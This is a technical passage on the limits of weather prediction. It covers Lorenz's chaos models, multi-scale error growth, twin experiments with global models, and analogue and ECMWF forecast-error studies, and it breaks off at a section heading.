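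For Lorenz's equations with the standard constants, $\lambda$ is about 0.906 per unit of the model's time, so an error doubles in about 0.77 units. This is close to the 0.7 units a typical circuit takes, as the tent curve would suggest.

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 1 in a system where $X$ swings between roughly −20 and 20. An initial error of 0.001 gives a useful forecast of $\ln(1000)/0.906\approx7.6$ time units. An initial error of one millionth extends the forecast to about 15 units, and one billionth extends it to about 23. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error adds 7.6 units, so prediction time has no upper limit. But a forecast of 100 units would need an initial error of around $10^{-39}$.

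The exponent is an average, and some forecasts last longer than others. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a small ring of starting states. The ring doesn't spread at all as the states move along if it starts in one part of the system, but if it starts nearly midway between the two spirals, it soon scatters across both, and there is no way to tell which spiral the real system will be on.

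Errors also don't grow in every direction. Lorenz calculated that during one circuit, a small cloud of starting states stretches along one direction but shrinks to 0.00007 of its original volume. States that begin well away from the spirals soon land on them, then diverge from each other as they go round. Two runs can therefore have the same long-term statistics, which are like climate, while differing on almost every individual circuit, which is like weather.

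None of this establishes how many days ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Lorenz wrote that the limit could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries". Almost twenty years later, Lorenz (1982) made the same point, noting that the atmosphere's lack of a regular cycle is enough to establish instability but not to determine how far ahead the uncertainty becomes large.

### A flow with many scales

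The 1963 equations describe convection cells of a single size, but the atmosphere has eddies of every size from thousands of kilometres down to millimetres, and the small ones change much faster. In the 1969 theory, an error in the smallest eddies spreads to successively larger ones until it reaches the highs and lows on the weather map. The time this takes determines how far ahead the largest scales can be forecast.

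A rough calculation shows why the climb can take a finite time from any starting point, however small. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength, so that small eddies have a large $k$. Let $E(k)$ be the energy spectrum, which gives the share of the wind's kinetic energy at each wavenumber. Eddies of a given size have a typical speed $v$ with $v^2\approx kE(k)$, and they turn over in a time

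$$\tau(k)\approx\frac{1}{kv}=k^{-3/2}\,E(k)^{-1/2}$$

The key assumption is that an error takes about one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues point out in *Atmospheric predictability* (2019) that $k$ and $E(k)$ can be combined into a time only as $\tau=[k^3E(k)]^{-1/2}$, so the time this spread takes must follow that formula if it depends on nothing else. For a spectrum $E(k)=Ak^{-n}$, the formula becomes $\tau=A^{-1/2}k^{(n-3)/2}$, as in *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024).

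In three-dimensional turbulence, $n$ is close to 5/3. An eddy one-eighth the size of another then moves at half the speed and turns over in a quarter of the time. Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by $2^{-2/3}\approx0.63$. If the largest eddies take $\tau_L$, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

$$T=\tau_L\,(1+0.63+0.40+0.25+\dots)=\frac{\tau_L}{1-2^{-2/3}}\approx2.7\,\tau_L$$

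A forecaster who has removed all errors down to ten halvings below the largest scale could extend the forecast by less than 1% by removing the rest. With $n=3$, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so the sum is $1+1+1+\dots$, which grows without limit. Removing the errors at each smaller scale would then always add the same amount of time to the forecast.

Lorenz himself started from an equation for two-dimensional flow and derived how the average energy of the errors would grow in 21 bands of scale, each half the size of the last, from 40,000 km down to 38 metres. When the error in a band had grown as large as it could, which meteorologists call saturation, he recorded the time and held the error at that size, where it went on affecting the errors in other bands. Leung and colleagues report that with the −5/3 spectrum, each halving of scale multiplied the gap between successive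 saturation times by about $2^{-2/3}$, as in the rough calculation. With a −7/3 spectrum the factor was $2^{-1/3}$. Lorenz extrapolated from these two cases and guessed that with a −3 spectrum the gaps wouldn't shrink at all.

Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, high- and low-pressure systems for a few days, and the largest weather patterns for a few weeks. By these figures, eliminating every error smaller than a cumulus cloud would extend the forecast of the largest patterns by only about an hour.

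Lorenz concluded from this that a deterministic system could be "observationally indistinguishable" from an indeterministic one. The equations are deterministic, so exactly the same starting state always has the same future. But an observer might twice see the atmosphere in what looks like the same state, and then see different weather follow. If the atmosphere behaved like the 1963 model, the observer could buy better instruments, wait for a closer match, and find that the two futures stayed together longer, with no limit to the improvement. In the 1969 theory, the improvement stops at a finite time. Beyond it, the two futures differ as much as two states picked at random, however closely they matched at the start. An observer would see the same thing if chance played a part in the weather, so no measurement could settle whether it did.

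Beyond that time, even a perfect simulation would predict where storms are no better than picking a past January day at random. Only an initial error of exactly zero would remove the limit. Palmer explains this with an example from the physicist Michael Berry. The smaller the piece of maggot you find in a bitten apple, the more of the maggot you must have eaten, but if you find none, you may have eaten none.

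### Objections to the equations and the spectrum

The main objection to the 1969 model is that its spectrum is inconsistent with its equation, which describes two-dimensional flow. A two-dimensional flow stirred at large scales has a spectral slope close to −3. According to Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, theory and observation also favour −3 for the atmosphere at the scale of highs and lows. Yet Lorenz assumed −5/3 at that scale for the results he emphasised. By his own reasoning, a slope of −3 would have given no finite limit to predictability.

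Rotunno and Snyder repaired the model by extending it to a second set of equations, the surface quasi-geostrophic equations. These are mathematically very similar to Lorenz's, but stirring at large scales does give them a −5/3 spectrum. The extended model gave limited predictability for these equations and unlimited predictability for two-dimensional flow with a −3 spectrum. Leung and colleagues take this as evidence that the slope of the spectrum matters much more than the choice of equations. A talk by Snyder (2004), *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, had already described a similar contrast in theoretical models of turbulence, with an intrinsic limit to predictability in three dimensions but apparently none in two.

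Another objection is that Lorenz's errors grow by a linear rule until a band saturates, which leaves out some of the ways eddies affect each other. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow without friction, the full interactions among a large number of variables can make the large scales more predictable. This is a reason to doubt that errors must always grow as Lorenz described, but the result is for two-dimensional flow, where the case for a finite limit is weakest.

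Aircraft measurements show that the real atmosphere has both slopes, roughly −3 at large scales and −5/3 below several hundred kilometres. To redo the rough calculation for this mixture, suppose the slope changes at 500 km, where eddies take a time $\tau$ to turn over. Eddies of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 km each take $\tau$, and all the smaller sizes together add $1.7\,\tau$, for a total of $6.7\,\tau$. So the small scales make the limit finite, but about three-quarters of the time comes from the large ones.

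Real forecasts also start with errors at large scales, which don't need to spread up from small ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors may often limit forecasts of features tens to hundreds of kilometres across more than errors spreading from the smallest scales do. Their finding concerns the practical limit with present observations, while Lorenz's sum concerns the intrinsic limit, which would remain even if nearly all the large-scale error were removed.

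### A finite limit from well-behaved equations

A theorem of the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya seems to rule out Lorenz's result for two-dimensional flow. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a fluid with viscosity. In two dimensions, if two solutions start with a difference of size $\lVert w(0)\rVert$, then at every time $t$ up to $T$

$$\lVert w(t)\rVert\le L(T)\,\lVert w(0)\rVert$$

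where $L(T)$ is a finite number. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ for a year, a forecaster need only start with an error below $\epsilon/L(T)$, with $T$ set to one year. The theorem holds whatever the spectrum, so in principle the flow is predictable indefinitely.

Leung and colleagues resolved the conflict by working out how large $L(T)$ is. It contains the exponential of a sum over the squares of the velocity gradients, and small eddies have steep gradients. For a spectrum with slope $-p$, the eddies between wavenumbers $k_1$ and $k_0$ contribute an amount proportional to

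$$\int_{k_1}^{k_0}k^{2-p}\,dk$$

When $p=5/3$, this grows as $k_0^{4/3}$, so each halving of the smallest eddies' size multiplies it by about 2.5, and $L(T)$ grows as its exponential. The initial error must therefore shrink exponentially as the model resolves finer eddies. But confining the error to smaller eddies, as Lorenz imagined, reduces it only as a power of their size, so with each refinement of the model the initial error exceeds the required level by a larger factor.

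$L(T)$ does eventually stop growing, at the scale of about a millimetre, where viscosity smooths out the flow. To reach that scale, weather models would have to resolve eddies seven or eight orders of magnitude smaller than they do now. The finite limit therefore applies to any forecasting system people could build, but it is not strictly a property of the equations.

The −3 case remains in dispute. Lorenz had guessed that the gaps between saturation times would not shrink, but when Leung and colleagues ran his model with that spectrum, the gaps shrank by a factor of $2^{-0.05}$ each time the scale halved. They also simulated the two-dimensional flow directly, in five pairs of runs with slightly different starting states, and found a factor of $2^{-0.24}$. Both factors imply a finite limit, about 29 times the longest gap for the model and 6.5 times for the direct simulations. However, the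 simulations covered only four or five halvings of scale in the relevant range, which is little basis for extrapolating to an infinite sum. The question matters less for the atmosphere because its small scales follow a −5/3 spectrum.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, join the 1963 and 1969 theories in one formula. They let the growth rate depend on the size of the error, and call this rate $\lambda(\delta)$ the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. For errors so small that viscosity matters, it is constant, as in the 1963 theory. For larger errors in a −5/3 flow, $\lambda(\delta)\approx\varepsilon/\delta^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy passes down to smaller eddies. Apart from a constant factor, the time for an error to grow from $\delta_0$ to $\Delta$ is then

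$$T\approx\frac{\Delta^2-\delta_0^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerated error, the forecast lasts 99% as long as it possibly could. Reducing the initial error to a thousandth of the tolerated error raises that to 99.9999%, whereas in the 1963 model the same reduction would triple the length of the forecast.

With small enough initial errors, a forecaster could in principle return to the regime where prediction time has no upper limit. Valadão and colleagues give the formula for how much the errors must shrink. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies 1 km across, which turn over in 100 seconds, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds would mean dividing the initial error by about $10^{13{,}700}$. Long before that, the error would be smaller than the random motion of the air's molecules, which nobody can measure or control.

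To see what that random motion does, they used a shell model, a highly simplified model of turbulence with a single velocity for each halving of scale. They started pairs of runs from identical states and gave each run different molecular noise. The runs in each pair diverged, and once the difference had outgrown the viscous scales, it grew at the same rate as in a model without noise. Even a perfect measurement of the starting state would therefore not have prevented the forecast error. A shell model doesn't represent location, so it can't show how an error spreads from place to place, but it covers a much wider range of scales than a full simulation could.

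### Two meanings of "butterfly effect"

Palmer argues that Lorenz meant something stronger by "butterfly effect" than sensitive dependence, which is how most people use the phrase. It goes back to a 1972 talk in which Lorenz informally presented his 1969 results, though most people trace it to the 1963 paper, whose model has two spirals that look like a butterfly's wings when plotted. In the talk's title, he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. He said that errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days, those in its individual clouds double faster, and those in the turbulence inside the clouds faster still. The 1963 equations can't describe this, because they contain no interaction between large and small scales.

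Palmer therefore calls the finite limit "the real butterfly effect". He had already separated the two ideas in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, where he noted that beyond the finite limit nobody could compute even which way a large circulation will be turning. The distinction matters for judging weather models, because a model's errors could double at a realistic rate at large scales and yet not grow any faster at small ones. Such a model would have sensitive dependence without the real butterfly effect. From here on, "butterfly effect" means the stronger claim that prediction has a finite limit.

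To show what the claim implies for forecasting, Palmer imagines a model that gives good forecasts for seven days, with perfect observations and errors only from its grid. Halving the grid spacing adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and an infinite number of halvings brings the total to 14 days. He chose these numbers for simplicity. With the factor of 0.63 for a −5/3 spectrum instead of 0.5, the total is about 19 days. Both totals overestimate the possible gain because they count everything the present grid already resolves as a single step, although a grid with 10 km spacing already includes most of the halvings that add much time.

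Palmer also thinks the butterfly effect undermines the usual kind of parameterization, which always gives the same result for the same large-scale conditions. If the small scales behave as if they were random, no such formula can be fully consistent. Forecasters began adding random variations to their parameterizations in 1999, and most weather models now include some. When Palmer wrote, it was still unknown whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have the property he describes. He linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

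In the shell model of Valadão and colleagues, viscosity damped a disturbance smaller than the viscous scale by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow. A real butterfly's flap might likewise fade until it was indistinguishable from molecular noise. The flap could still change the weather in theory, but the noise would do so even without the butterfly.

### Where the two weeks came from

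*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) traces the two-week limit to 1966, when a committee under Charney derived it from a weather model in which errors doubled every five days. Meteorologists often say instead that Lorenz's 1969 paper established the limit. A follow-up, *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, calls it a hypothesis and compares it to Moore's law, an extrapolation of progress in computer chips.

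Shen and colleagues argue that neither of Lorenz's models can determine how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Lorenz agreed about the 1963 model, recalling in a 2007 interview that it had shown there were limits, but not "whether they were a week or year or what".

The 1969 model gives numerical estimates, but Shen and colleagues list several reasons to distrust them. The model leaves out heating, friction and the energy that storms draw from temperature contrasts, and it treats all places and directions alike. Its equations don't contain enough information to determine the average growth of errors, so Lorenz had to add a statistical assumption. He later described such assumptions as being of "questionable validity", though he added that the results agreed reasonably well with those of ordinary models. Converting the model's time into days also depends on a wind speed that he had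 to choose, 17.2 metres per second.

In 1984, Lorenz found a serious mismatch between his 1969 model and ECMWF's forecasting model of the time. Small errors took 2 to 2.5 days to double in the forecasting model, but errors at comparable scales in the 1969 model had already saturated within about a day. Lorenz tried an energy spectrum with a gap, meaning a range of scales with little energy. This raised predictability at scales of 625 to 1,250 km from about one day to four, closer to the forecasting model. In related calculations, a gap raised the limit at the largest scale from 16.3 days to 20.6. Since changing one uncertain input changed the limit by days, a figure near two weeks from this model is weak evidence that the atmosphere's limit is two weeks.

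Other parts of the critique matter less, because the case for a finite limit doesn't depend on the 1969 model alone. Shen and colleagues stress that the model is linear between one saturation and the next, and so is neither chaotic nor a proper model of turbulence. They also note that Lorenz hardly cited it in his later work on predictability, where he used other models, including the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, which couples slow variables to fast ones. But the turnover-time calculation gives the same exponents without Lorenz's statistical assumption, and the fully nonlinear shell model shows the same pattern of growth.

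Shen and colleagues are optimistic, and point to individual simulations that stayed realistic for up to 30 days. Their history removes a reason for treating two weeks as a law of nature. But it gives no reason to expect a longer limit, because the model can neither establish nor rule out a two-week limit.

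## Twin experiments with physics-based models

A full weather model includes the heating, friction and storms that Lorenz's 1969 equations leave out, so meteorologists use such models to estimate the intrinsic limit more directly. In an identical-twin experiment, they run the model twice from nearly identical starting states and measure how long the two runs stay alike. One run represents the real weather, and the other represents a forecast from an almost perfect initial condition. Both runs use the same model, so model error can't contribute to the difference between them.

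The usual measure of that difference is the difference kinetic energy (DKE), which Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, define as the variance of the horizontal wind across an ensemble:

$$\text{DKE}=\operatorname{var}(u)+\operatorname{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ is the eastward wind and $v$ the northward wind. With only two runs, the DKE is half the squared difference in $u$ plus half the squared difference in $v$. If the wind at some point blows from the west at 10 metres per second in one run and 14 in the other, the DKE there is 8 m²/s². Because the differences are squared, reducing the wind difference to a tenth reduces the DKE to a hundredth.

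DKE saturates when the two runs have no more in common than the weather on two days picked at random from the same season. Some researchers consider the weather predictable until then. George Craig sets the limit earlier, when DKE reaches half its saturation level, which corresponds roughly to the usual threshold of 0.6 in anomaly correlation. The two limits can differ by several days for the same pair of runs.

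### Charney's committee and the five-day doubling time

Warren Washington, a pioneer of climate modelling, describes an early twin experiment in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*. He ran the atmospheric model of Yale Mintz's group on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeating part of an earlier simulation with a small wave added to the temperatures. He plotted the difference between the two runs and showed the graph to Jule Charney. The difference levelled off after three to four weeks. By then the two runs had entirely different storms, though their long-term averages were the same.

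Charney's committee also had results from two other models. It settled on five days as a reasonable doubling time for small errors and published its conclusions in the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966). According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the committee relied on the most realistic model available and put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

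The two-week limit is an extrapolation from the five-day doubling time, and it depends on the size of the initial error. An error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in two weeks, so it saturates by then if it starts at about a seventh of its maximum size. Halving the initial error delays saturation by five days, to 19 days. A constant doubling time therefore sets no intrinsic limit, as in Lorenz's 1963 model.

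The two-week figure still stands, even though the doubling time in the 1966 calculation also turned out to be too long. Lorenz (1975) reported that later global models generally gave doubling times of two to four days, and by the 2000s the usual estimates were 1.2 to 1.7 days. With a doubling time of 1.7 days, an error grows about 300-fold in two weeks.

### Three stages of error growth

The models of the 1960s had grids far too coarse to simulate thunderstorms. As computers improved, researchers could run models that represented convection directly, at first over only part of the globe. In 2007, Fuqing Zhang and others used such simulations to describe error growth in three stages, which Selz and Craig summarise.

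Very small errors first grow where moist air is rising and its water vapour is condensing. Condensation releases heat, which makes the air rise faster, so a slight difference in temperature can affect whether a cloud grows into a storm. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two runs are unrelated.

In the second stage, the differences spread beyond the clouds through air flowing away from the cloud tops and through gravity waves, ripples in which buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its original height. The disturbed winds and pressures then adjust towards geostrophic balance, the relation between pressure and wind that holds in large weather systems.

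In the third stage, the balanced differences grow along with the highs and lows, until even the planet's largest weather patterns differ. Ordinary forecasts go straight to this stage because their initial errors are already large.

A regional model can't properly simulate the third stage because it needs weather supplied at its edges, and if both runs receive the same weather there, their large-scale patterns can't diverge freely. Testing all three stages together required a global model with a grid fine enough to simulate convection.

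### Seventeen days on a four-kilometre grid

*Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) used a global model with a 4 km grid and about 37 million cells in each layer. A control run simulated three weeks of October and November 2012. Judt then restarted the model from states saved during the control run, adding random noise to the temperatures with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, far below any measurement error. Three of these runs lasted 20, 15 and 10 days.

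The difference energy, which here also included temperature, at first doubled in less than an hour. Halving the initial noise would therefore have extended the forecast by less than an hour. Growth slowed steadily over the first two days, as expected in a flow with a −5/3 spectrum. From about day 2 to day 13 it was close to exponential, with a doubling time of 1.6 days. Judt attributes this phase to baroclinic instability, the process by which highs and lows draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. The difference reached saturation on day 17.

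Only the 20-day run lasted long enough for its errors to saturate, so Judt prefers to give the limit as "around 2–3 weeks". The saturation level also came from a reanalysis with 80 km grid spacing, which misses some of the wind's small-scale variability, so the true limit in this model could be somewhat later. The errors grew at all scales at once, though fastest at the smallest scales at first, rather than spreading step by step from small eddies to large ones as in Lorenz's 1969 account.

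Judt later divided the results by latitude and found that the tropics stay predictable for more than 20 days, longer than the middle latitudes or the polar regions. The tropics lack baroclinic instability, the main process that amplifies errors further north and south. Tropical forecasting is still difficult in practice. *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications* (Keane, 2025) describes a lack of short-term predictability in the region.

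A forecast can still hold information of interest after its score has saturated. By day 5, the differences on the scale of individual storm systems were nearly saturated. Yet on day 7.5, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place in both runs and looked much the same. Squared differences at fixed points measure the whole wind field, so they can miss how well a model predicts a particular storm.

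### What a tenfold improvement would gain

Judt used only one size of perturbation. To see whether a limit is finite, researchers have to shrink the initial error and check whether each further reduction extends predictability by less. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), using ECMWF's 9 km forecasting model. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by ECMWF's estimate of its own analysis error in one set of ensembles and by a tenth of that in the other.

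The ensembles saturated after 10 to 12 days with realistic initial errors and after 14 to 15 days with the smaller errors. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 at around day 10 with realistic errors and between days 13 and 15 with the smaller ones, so a tenfold improvement in the initial condition would gain three to five days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the error would gain two days. A tenfold reduction is a little over three halvings, so it would gain nearly seven days if every halving gained as much as the first.

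Forecasts for early January 2016 illustrate the loss of predictability. Northern Europe was more than 5 °C colder than normal, but the 15-day forecast from 24 December missed the cold. One of the runs with reduced errors had slightly mild weather there on the same date, and extreme cold over most of the United States, where the real weather was near normal.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the errors with a short equation, adapted from one that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

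$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=(\alpha\varepsilon+\beta)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error variance as a fraction of its saturation value. The factor $1-\varepsilon$ makes growth stop at saturation. The rate $\alpha$ describes growth in proportion to the existing error, mainly through baroclinic instability, and $\beta$ describes error that keeps arriving from small scales however good the initial condition is. Starting from $\varepsilon_0$, the error reaches half of saturation after

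$$T=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\,\ln\frac{(\alpha+2\beta)(1-\varepsilon_0)}{\alpha\varepsilon_0+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, $T$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon_0$ shrinks, as in Lorenz's 1963 theory. If $\beta$ is even slightly above zero, $T$ has a maximum. With the illustrative values $\alpha=0.45$ and $\beta=0.001$ per day, an initial variance of 1% gives a $T$ of 9.8 days. Cutting the wind error tenfold reduces the variance to 0.01% and raises $T$ to 13.5 days, but removing the remaining initial error adds only about two more hours. With $\beta=0$, each tenfold cut in wind error would add about ten days.

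The limit at zero error is still an extrapolation, because the smallest initial error Zhang and colleagues tested was a tenth of today's. They had the resources for only one check with a different model, a single pair of ten-day runs on a 3 km grid with no convection parameterization. The two runs diverged at much the same rate as those in the ECMWF model.

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, directly tested smaller initial errors using the global version of ICON, the German Weather Service's model, on a 40 km grid. For each of 12 dates spread over a year, they ran five 31-day simulations, with initial errors at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of present levels. Cutting the errors to a tenth added four to five days of predictability, and cutting them further added little. At about that level, rapid growth from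 small scales also replaced direct growth at large scales as the main source of error. Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, put the resulting limit at about 17 days and quote an estimate that forecasters could reach it in 40 to 50 years at the recent rate of improvement.

A 40 km grid is too coarse for individual storms, so Selz and colleagues represented convection with a parameterization that includes random numbers, and gave each of the five runs a different random sequence. The runs would have drifted apart even from identical states, so the design itself imposed a finite limit on predictability. But when they repeated the test with a convection scheme that had no random part, predictability lasted only 5–10% longer (one or two days on a 17-day limit), and only when the initial errors were small.

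### Do the smallest errors matter in practice?

Durran and Gingrich studied two winter storms and found the largest initial errors at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that butterflies have no practical importance, because tiny, unavoidable errors in large weather systems do the same damage.

Durran and Gingrich's argument uses the same −5/3 spectrum as the case for a finite limit. With that spectrum, the energy density at a wavelength of 400 km is $40^{5/3}\approx470$ times that at 10 km. An error that swamps the 10 km motions therefore has the same absolute size as one with 0.2% of the energy at 400 km. They found that in simple turbulence models the absolute size of an error matters, almost regardless of its scale. (They also apply the 0.2% to wind speeds, but energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the matching wind error is closer to 5%.) If butterflies all over the world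 flapped together and swamped the motions at 10 cm, the equivalent error at 400 km would have a billionth of one percent of the energy there.

Large-scale errors do this damage because they spread quickly to smaller scales. If a forecast puts a front slightly in the wrong place, its rain bands will be in the wrong place too. Lorenz had already seen the effect in 1969, when he moved the initial error from a very small scale to the largest and predictability disappeared just as fast. Durran and Gingrich tested the effect in an improved version of his model and found that removing all initial errors at wavelengths below 400 km made virtually no difference from hour 6 onward. When they instead removed the errors above 400 km, the error at 100 km took about three times as long to reach a third of its saturation level.

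That very simple model has no baroclinic instability and can't describe convective clouds, the two main causes of error growth in the twin experiments. Durran and Weyn (2016) therefore repeated the test with a much more complete cloud model, simulating lines of thunderstorms. In *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies*, they conclude that for forecasts more than three or four hours ahead, reducing errors at scales around 100 km is likely to help more than reducing errors at much smaller scales.

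Later twin experiments support the objection for present forecasts. Selz and colleagues found that error growth from small scales is unimportant on average at today's error levels. Sun and Zhang (2016) reached a similar conclusion with idealised storms in *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*. They found that when the initial errors are large in both spatial scale and magnitude, the storms' own growth amplifies them and controls the forecast's accuracy. Judt estimated that knowing the small scales almost perfectly would add at most two days to forecasts compared with knowing only the large scales.

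A forecasting centre should therefore follow Durran and Gingrich and spend its money on the large scales first. Their result doesn't remove the intrinsic limit, because in the full models clouds produce new errors within hours once the large-scale errors are small enough. Individual cases may also differ from the average. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that the effect comes and goes in the atmosphere, and that ensembles can be used to predict when it will be strong.

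### The model's limit and the atmosphere's

A twin experiment measures how fast two runs of a model diverge. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere to check the result, so it should be treated with caution. The 1966 committee used the best model available, and its estimate of the doubling time was about three times too long.

The recent estimates agree much better than earlier ones. Four models with different grids and programs all point to a limit of roughly two to three weeks, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk in one program. But the models are not fully independent, because they all start from the same physical laws and have to approximate whatever their grids can't represent. If they all make clouds too sensitive to small changes, or not sensitive enough, their estimates could be similar but wrong.

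Zhang and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too long than too short, since finer models will probably include more small-scale instabilities and make errors grow faster. They accept that processes still missing from the models could have the opposite effect. Hakim and colleagues doubt that small scales limit prediction of the real atmosphere at all, because machine-learning hindcasts have shown skill beyond the limit found in physics-based models. Another twin experiment can't settle this disagreement, since both runs would share the same assumptions about how clouds behave.

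## The forecast record: past lookalikes, error growth and ensembles

A rough twin experiment is also possible with the real atmosphere, because it sometimes comes close to a state it has been in before. A meteorologist who finds two similar weather maps from different years, called analogues, can treat one as a copy of the other with a small error, then use the archive to measure how quickly they diverged. Both maps come from the real atmosphere, so the comparison includes any effect real clouds have on small errors and doesn't depend on how a model represents clouds.

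### The search for two similar days

Lorenz carried out this search in a 1969 study separate from his theory of that year. Dockery (1972) describes the method in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised. Lorenz took the records from 1963 to 1967 and compared each state of the atmosphere with states from other years that fell within a month of the same date, which gave him more than 400,000 pairs. According to UCAR (2017), his maps covered the Northern Hemisphere at pressures of 850, 500 and 200 hectopascals, or roughly 1.5, 5.5 and 12 km up. He measured the difference between two states by comparing the heights at which the air reached those pressures.

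He found no good matches. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. The differences in the best pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, which would double them in about eight days. But errors grow more slowly as they approach saturation, so eight days is an upper bound on the doubling time of a small error.

To estimate that doubling time, Lorenz assumed that errors follow

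$$\frac{dE}{dt}=aE(1-E)$$

where $E$ is the difference as a fraction of its final value and $a$ is the growth rate of a very small error. Suppose the best pairs start at $E=0.65$ and grow by 9.5% a day. The factor $1-E$ is then 0.35, so a very small error would grow at 27% a day and double in about 2.5 days, which is the figure Lorenz obtained. The assumption matters a great deal here. If the last factor were $1-E^2$, the same pairs would imply a doubling time of about 4.2 days. Lorenz later described the results of his assumption as reasonable but "not readily verifiable".

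Dockery instead looked for analogues in a laboratory, using a rotating pan of water. The water, warm at the rim and cold at the centre, forms a jet stream and travelling storms much like those of the middle latitudes. A hundred photographs of the surface again included no truly good matches. The smallest differences doubled in 6.6 "days". The same extrapolation gave a doubling time of 1.7 "days" for very small errors, which is not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5. The pan has no water vapour, so this agreement is not evidence about the effect of clouds.

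A longer archive would improve the matches only slowly. Lorenz estimated that finding a pair of weather states half as different as the average pair would take 140 years of data. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that finding a match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take about $10^{30}$ years.

The number is so large because every independent feature of the map has to match at once. If a past map has a one in ten chance of matching today's in any one feature, it has a one in a thousand chance of matching in three and a one in $10^{30}$ chance of matching in thirty. A small region has only a few independent features, so a few decades of data often contain a usable match. Neural networks trained on those same decades don't need to find a match for the whole map. Forecasters still use analogues, mainly to prepare the inputs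 of physics-based models and correct their outputs, as UCAR notes.

Forecasting from an analogue is a very simple kind of emulation that predicts a repeat of what happened last time. The atmosphere itself produced the earlier sequence, so the mechanism behind the forecast is exactly right. The forecast still fails because the earlier sequence started from a state different from the current one.

### A hundred days of ECMWF forecasts

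By 1980, ECMWF was issuing a ten-day forecast every day, which gave Lorenz a much better supply of similar states. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), he used the forecasts for the 100 days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981 and needed no new model runs.

Consider Monday's weather. ECMWF had an analysis for Monday and also a one-day forecast for Monday, made on Sunday. The two differed slightly. Running the model forward one more day from each gives the one-day and two-day forecasts for Tuesday, both of which ECMWF had already stored. The difference between them shows how far the model had amplified Monday's difference. Writing $z_j$ for the $j$-day forecast of the 500-hectopascal height, he calculated

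$$E_{jk}=\sqrt{\overline{(z_j-z_k)^2}}$$

for every pair of lead times, where the bar is an average over the globe and all 100 days, and $z_0$ is the analysis. When $j=0$, this is the ordinary forecast error, which measures how quickly the model and the atmosphere part company. With $k-j$ fixed at one day, it measures how quickly two runs of the same model do.

The smallest difference, 25 metres, took about 3.5 days to double. Growth then slowed, and the differences approached a limit of about 110 metres. Fitting the equation from the analogue study gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors, close to the 2.5 days from real weather. The match is mild evidence that the model amplified errors as the atmosphere does, though both numbers depend on the same extrapolation.

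The forecast error grew about twice as fast as two runs of the model diverged. A perfect model would have closed that gap, so its size showed how much the forecasts could improve. Part of the gap came from simple faults. Lorenz corrected the forecasts' average and variability and looked only at the Northern Hemisphere, where observations were denser. The error then grew only about a third faster than the model's own runs diverged. The doubling time also fell to 1.85 days, which he attributed partly to the season, since northern storms are most active in winter.

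He used these figures to put bounds on predictability. The skill forecasters already achieve is a lower bound, because nobody can forecast something unpredictable day after day. The divergence of the model's runs gives an upper bound, provided the first day's forecast doesn't improve. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1981, and 13.5-day forecasts as good as the ten-day ones. Halving the error of the one-day forecast would add another two days.

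Lorenz also gave a pessimistic view, in which the doubling time would keep falling as models became more realistic. *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002) reports that it had fallen to 1.5 days or less by 1995, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less time than Lorenz expected.

### The gain in skill since 1980

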